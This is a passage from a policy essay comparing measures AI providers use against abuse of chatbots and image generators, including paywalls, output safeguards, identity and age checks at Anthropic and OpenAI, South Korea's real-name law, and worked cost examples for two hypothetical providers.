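A provider can also keep anonymous access but make it stricter. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in April 2024 to reach "anyone curious about its capabilities", according to OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly*. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's condition that signed-out users would face blocks on "a wider range of categories" of prompts and answers.

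### Whether a general restriction is unfair

Many people feel that a company shouldn't restrict everyone for what a few have done. The usual reply is that nobody is owed free use of a service that costs money to run. A bakery that stops giving out samples because some people empty the tray hasn't wronged its other customers, even if they miss the samples.

This reply works well for trial abuse, where harmless users lose a gift they had no claim to. It is weaker for content abuse. Suppose an output safeguard would stop more of the abuse than a paywall and shut out hardly anybody. If the company chooses the paywall because it is quicker or brings in money, harmless users can fairly complain about losing access, even if they had no right to free pictures. The people in the fake nudes have a stronger complaint, since they never used the service and the paywall protects them less.

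If no better measure is available, the complaint is much weaker. Sparing someone a fake nude matters more than letting people make birthday cards, even when fifty people lose access for each abuser who leaves. So whether a general restriction is fair depends mostly on what else the provider could have done.

### What each measure stops

| Measure | What it mainly stops | Whom it shuts out | How it fails |
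|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Throwaway accounts, casual abuse | People without a card or spare money | Determined abusers pay |
| Output safeguard for all users | Requests and pictures it recognises | People with a good reason to make similar pictures | Abusers reword requests or stay just inside the rule |
| Removing the abused feature | All abuse through that feature | Everyone who used it harmlessly | Another feature does the same job |
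| Rate limit | Bulk production | Heavy users | One picture can be enough |
| One trial per person | Throwaway accounts | People who share a phone or won't give a number | Abusers rent phone numbers |
| Delay for new accounts | Impulsive abuse, quick returns after a ban | Newcomers in a hurry | Abusers open accounts in advance |
| Identity check | Returns after a ban, abuse by people afraid of being traced | People who lack documents or won't show them | Stolen documents, wrong decisions, data breaches |
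| Unique-person credential | Throwaway accounts, returns after a ban | People whom no issuer has enrolled | Abusers rent or steal credentials |

Only the output safeguard and the removal of a feature restrict which pictures a user can get. The other measures limit who can use the generator, or when and how much, so they do little to stop an established subscriber from making one fake nude.

Removing a feature is crude but quick, and users can't get around it by rephrasing a request. A company can also remove only part of a feature. X could have let users edit photos they uploaded but not photos that strangers had posted. Someone could still have saved a stranger's photo and uploaded it, but many casual abusers might not have bothered.

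Rate limits reduce the number of abusive pictures. If each abuser makes 20 a day, a daily limit of five cuts the total by 75% without affecting most harmless users. But each abuser can still make fakes of five different people every day.

A delay has the opposite weakness. If new accounts must wait a week before they can edit photos, someone acting on impulse will probably lose interest. But someone who opens fifty throwaway accounts every day only has to wait the first week, after which fifty accounts become usable each day. The delay helps against them only if the provider uses the week to look for accounts run by the same person.

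Providers can also act against individual offenders without restricting everyone else. When ChatGPT detects a request for child sexual abuse material, it stops the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the account, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. People without an account may also see warnings, but OpenAI has no account to suspend. An offender can therefore open a new session, which is the strongest practical argument against anonymous access.

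### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, for official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Claude was the first major AI chatbot to require this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026). A spokesperson said the company asked in a small number of cases where it saw signs of "potentially fraudulent or abusive behaviour", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

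Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists broader triggers, including the use of "certain capabilities", routine integrity checks, and other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic says it verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and comply with the law. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance when it reviews an appeal, and says it does not train its models on them.

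Paying for a consumer plan does not exempt users from age and identity checks. The privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 allows these checks on Free, Pro and Max accounts but not on business plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The policy also covers facial geometry templates, measurements of a face that may count as biometric data under some American state laws (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, said the checks gave a small group of users with flagged accounts a way to appeal instead of losing access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

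OpenAI's main check concerns age. Since January 2026 its software has guessed whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signs such as conversation topics, login times and the age of the account (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). Some places require an age check by law (OpenAI, *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*), and in Italy OpenAI has deactivated accounts whose holders missed the deadline for verifying their age. For some products and models, OpenAI also requires proof of identity or business details, and each person can verify only one account or organization (OpenAI, *API Organization Verification*). When OpenAI introduced these checks for developers in 2025, it blamed "a small minority" who deliberately broke its rules (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*).

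| Check | Trigger | What the user shows | If the user doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, identity | Signs of abuse, certain features, routine checks | Physical photo ID, perhaps a selfie | Can retry or ask for help, but may be unable to send prompts meanwhile |
| Claude, age | Signs that the user is under 18 | A selfie, ID or an age-proof app | Account stays disabled |
| ChatGPT, age | Software predicts that the user is under 18 | A selfie, ID or both | Account stays in a restricted teen version |
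| ChatGPT, age in Italy | Legal requirement | A selfie, ID or both | OpenAI deactivates the account after a deadline |
| OpenAI, some products and models | Request for access | Physical photo ID, perhaps a selfie, or business documents | Keeps existing access |

According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks for official ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services, and it allows no exceptions.

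Both companies still offer free chat. Claude requires an account and a statement that the user is over 18. ChatGPT still works without an account in supported countries, including Europe and the UK, though signed-out users can have only one conversation at a time and OpenAI may ask some of them to log in first. *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, prematurely announces the end of AI's anonymous era in its headline.

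More people can produce an ID than can pay online. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*, although coverage is lower in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa. An identity check therefore excludes fewer poor people than a paywall does, but more people who have a reason to hide their identity. Anthropic and OpenAI's identity checks for their products also refuse digital IDs and student cards, which will exclude some young people who have no other ID.

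### Complaints and mistakes

In October 2026 several Claude users, including some in Georgia and Armenia, said that Anthropic had blocked them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic had charged him two days earlier and did not explain the block.

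Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but its policy restricts places and does not mention nationality. Nationality may not have been the reason for the bans. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independent evidence that it was, and UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reported that some people passed verification with Russian driving licences. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "account creation from an unsupported location" as one reason for a ban after verification, so some of the banned users may have opened their accounts in Russia before they moved. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza reported the complaints.

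Whatever the cause, the subscriber in New Zealand lost his account without being told why, even though he had paid and proved his identity. Russian dissidents abroad often have only a Russian passport. If that passport does trigger a ban, the check shuts out some of the people with the best reasons to distrust identity checks.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers bans of every kind, not only those after identity checks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 0.4% of all bans but nearly 11% of those appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong just as often, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since innocent users have more reason to appeal and many of the banned accounts may have been throwaways,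 but it could well exceed 42,000.

Mistaken suspensions can also affect a whole company. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial firm, locking the firm's employees out of their work, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026).

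OpenAI's age prediction misclassifies both minors and adults. It classed about 12% of minors as adults, The Decoder reported in March 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. It also put adults, including paying subscribers, into the teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then misclassify more adults. Some of them would leave. One Reddit user promised to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

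If OpenAI mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can still use a limited chatbot, except where the law requires an age check. Anthropic locks a misjudged adult out of Claude until they prove their age. Since every detection system makes errors, a check that limits features does less harm than one that locks people out.

Neither company seems to have published evidence that its checks reduced abuse. The age checks would be of little use for identifying abusers, which they were not designed to do. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days of an OpenAI age check, and OpenAI keeps only a date of birth or an estimated age. This protects users if hackers get in, but it also means nobody could use the ID or selfie to trace an abuser a month later.

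### South Korea's real-name rule

The best-known test of identification on a national scale took place in South Korea. From July 2007, the law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments, usually through their state-issued resident registration numbers. Users could still post under a nickname, so the website and the police could identify them but other readers could not. An identity check on a chatbot has much the same effect.

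Abuse fell only slightly by the official measure. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator at the time, classed 13.9% of comments as malicious in 2007. The share fell by 0.9 percentage points the following year, a drop of about one-fifteenth, and some of that drop may have had other causes.

In a 2012 analysis, Daegon Cho, Soodong Kim and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour falling by as much as 30% overall. People who posted only one or two comments changed the most, while frequent commenters hardly changed. This fits the earlier distinction between casual and determined abusers.

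In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular services in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and registration numbers. Korean websites had collected registration numbers before the law, so the law was not solely to blame, but it gave them a reason to continue.

On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It accepted the aim of reducing abuse but found no clear sign that illegal posts had declined. Users had moved to foreign websites that the law did not cover, and foreigners without a registration number could not comment. The court also pointed to less restrictive methods, such as tracing offenders through IP addresses and removing illegal posts.

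An identity check on an image generator could do better or worse than this. Someone making a fake nude of a real person has more to fear from the police than someone posting an insult, so knowing that the company has their name may deter them more. But many AI-made pictures stay private, while everyone could read the Korean comments, so fewer people would notice the abuse. The Korean results are reason enough not to expect identification alone to reduce abuse by much.

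### Proving uniqueness without giving a name

To stop people from returning on new accounts, a provider needs to know that two accounts belong to the same person, but not that person's name. Friedman and Resnick proposed a pseudonym that people could not replace, and in 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues developed a similar idea for the age of AI, called "personhood credentials".

An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential, then stores one on their phone. When that person signs up to a chatbot, the phone calculates a pseudonym from the credential and the name of the service. The credential always produces the same pseudonym on that service and an unrelated one on every other service. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential, without revealing which one. If the provider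 bans the pseudonym, the person cannot return under another. Neither the provider nor the issuer can link the pseudonym to the person if the cryptography is sound.

Permanent pseudonyms would be close to ideal for preventing trial abuse. They would also make bans for content abuse stick, but they would not give the police a name, and people could sell or lend their credentials. Mistaken bans would be much harder to escape. A wrongly banned user can now open another account, which is against the rules but limits the damage. Providers would therefore need a much better appeals process.

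No large AI generator seems to accept such credentials yet, but one of Claude's age checks is similar. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users can prove they are over 18 through the app of Yoti, an age-checking company, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. Because the check proves only age, one adult could use it for several accounts.

### A choice for two providers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Provider A gives each new user 25 free pictures, which cost it 55 cents per account. People open 100,000 accounts each month. Of these, 60,000 are throwaways that belong to 3,000 people, and the pictures are mostly landscapes. The other 40,000 belong to honest newcomers, of whom 2,000 subscribe. Each subscriber is worth $60 to Provider A after costs.

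If Provider A ends the trial, it saves $55,000 a month in computing. If half of the 2,000 newcomers would not subscribe without trying the product first, it also loses $60,000. It could instead require a phone number and allow one trial per number. Suppose this stops 90% of the throwaways but also puts off 10% of honest newcomers.

| Measure | Computing saved per month | Subscription value lost | Result |
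|---|---|---|---|
| End the free trial | $55,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 worse off |
| One trial per phone number | $31,900 | $12,000 | $19,900 better off |
| Output safeguard | Nothing | Nothing | No change |

Provider A should keep the trial and limit it to one per person. If the company runs short of chips, it can suspend the trial for a few weeks, as Midjourney did at first. An identity check would be disproportionate, since few honest people will scan a passport to get 25 pictures.

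People use Provider B's photo editor to make 10,000 sexualized edits of real people a day. Free users make 8,000 of them and subscribers make 2,000. Suppose that under a paywall, one-tenth of the free users' abuse would continue and 3% of the harmless free users would stay. Suppose also that a safeguard would block 90% of abusive requests from all users.

| Measure | Abusive edits left per day | Cost to harmless users |
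|---|---|---|
| One account per person | About 10,000 | Some won't give a phone number |
| Paywall | 2,800 | 97% of free users lose the editor |
| Safeguard | 1,000 | It wrongly refuses a few requests |
| Safeguard and paywall | 280 | Both of the above |
| Switching off edits of people | Close to none | Nobody can edit pictures of people, even their own |

The measure that was best for Provider A would prevent almost no abuse for Provider B, because an abuser needs only one account. The safeguard prevents more abuse than the paywall and shuts out fewer people. Adding the paywall to the safeguard would prevent another 720 edits a day, which is a serious argument for it, but improving the safeguard until it blocks 98% of abusive requests would leave only 200 a day and shut out far fewer people. In the European Union, Provider B also needs an effective safeguard to comply with the new ban on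 systems that produce intimate images without consent.

A safeguard takes time to build and test, so Provider B should switch off edits of people on the first day, for both subscribers and free users and in all its products. It can switch them back on when outside testers can no longer get around the safeguard with ordinary rewording. If some abuse continues, it can restrict the feature to accounts more than a few weeks old and ask for ID only from users whose requests it has flagged.

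Provider A can decide by comparing sums of money, because it pays for nearly all of the abuse. If 10% of the throwaway accounts remain, they cost it $3,300 a month, which it may reasonably decide is too little to act on. If 10% of the abusive edits remain at Provider B, up to 1,000 people a day appear in sexualized pictures they never agreed to. Those pictures cost Provider B almost nothing, so it would do too little if it decided the same way.
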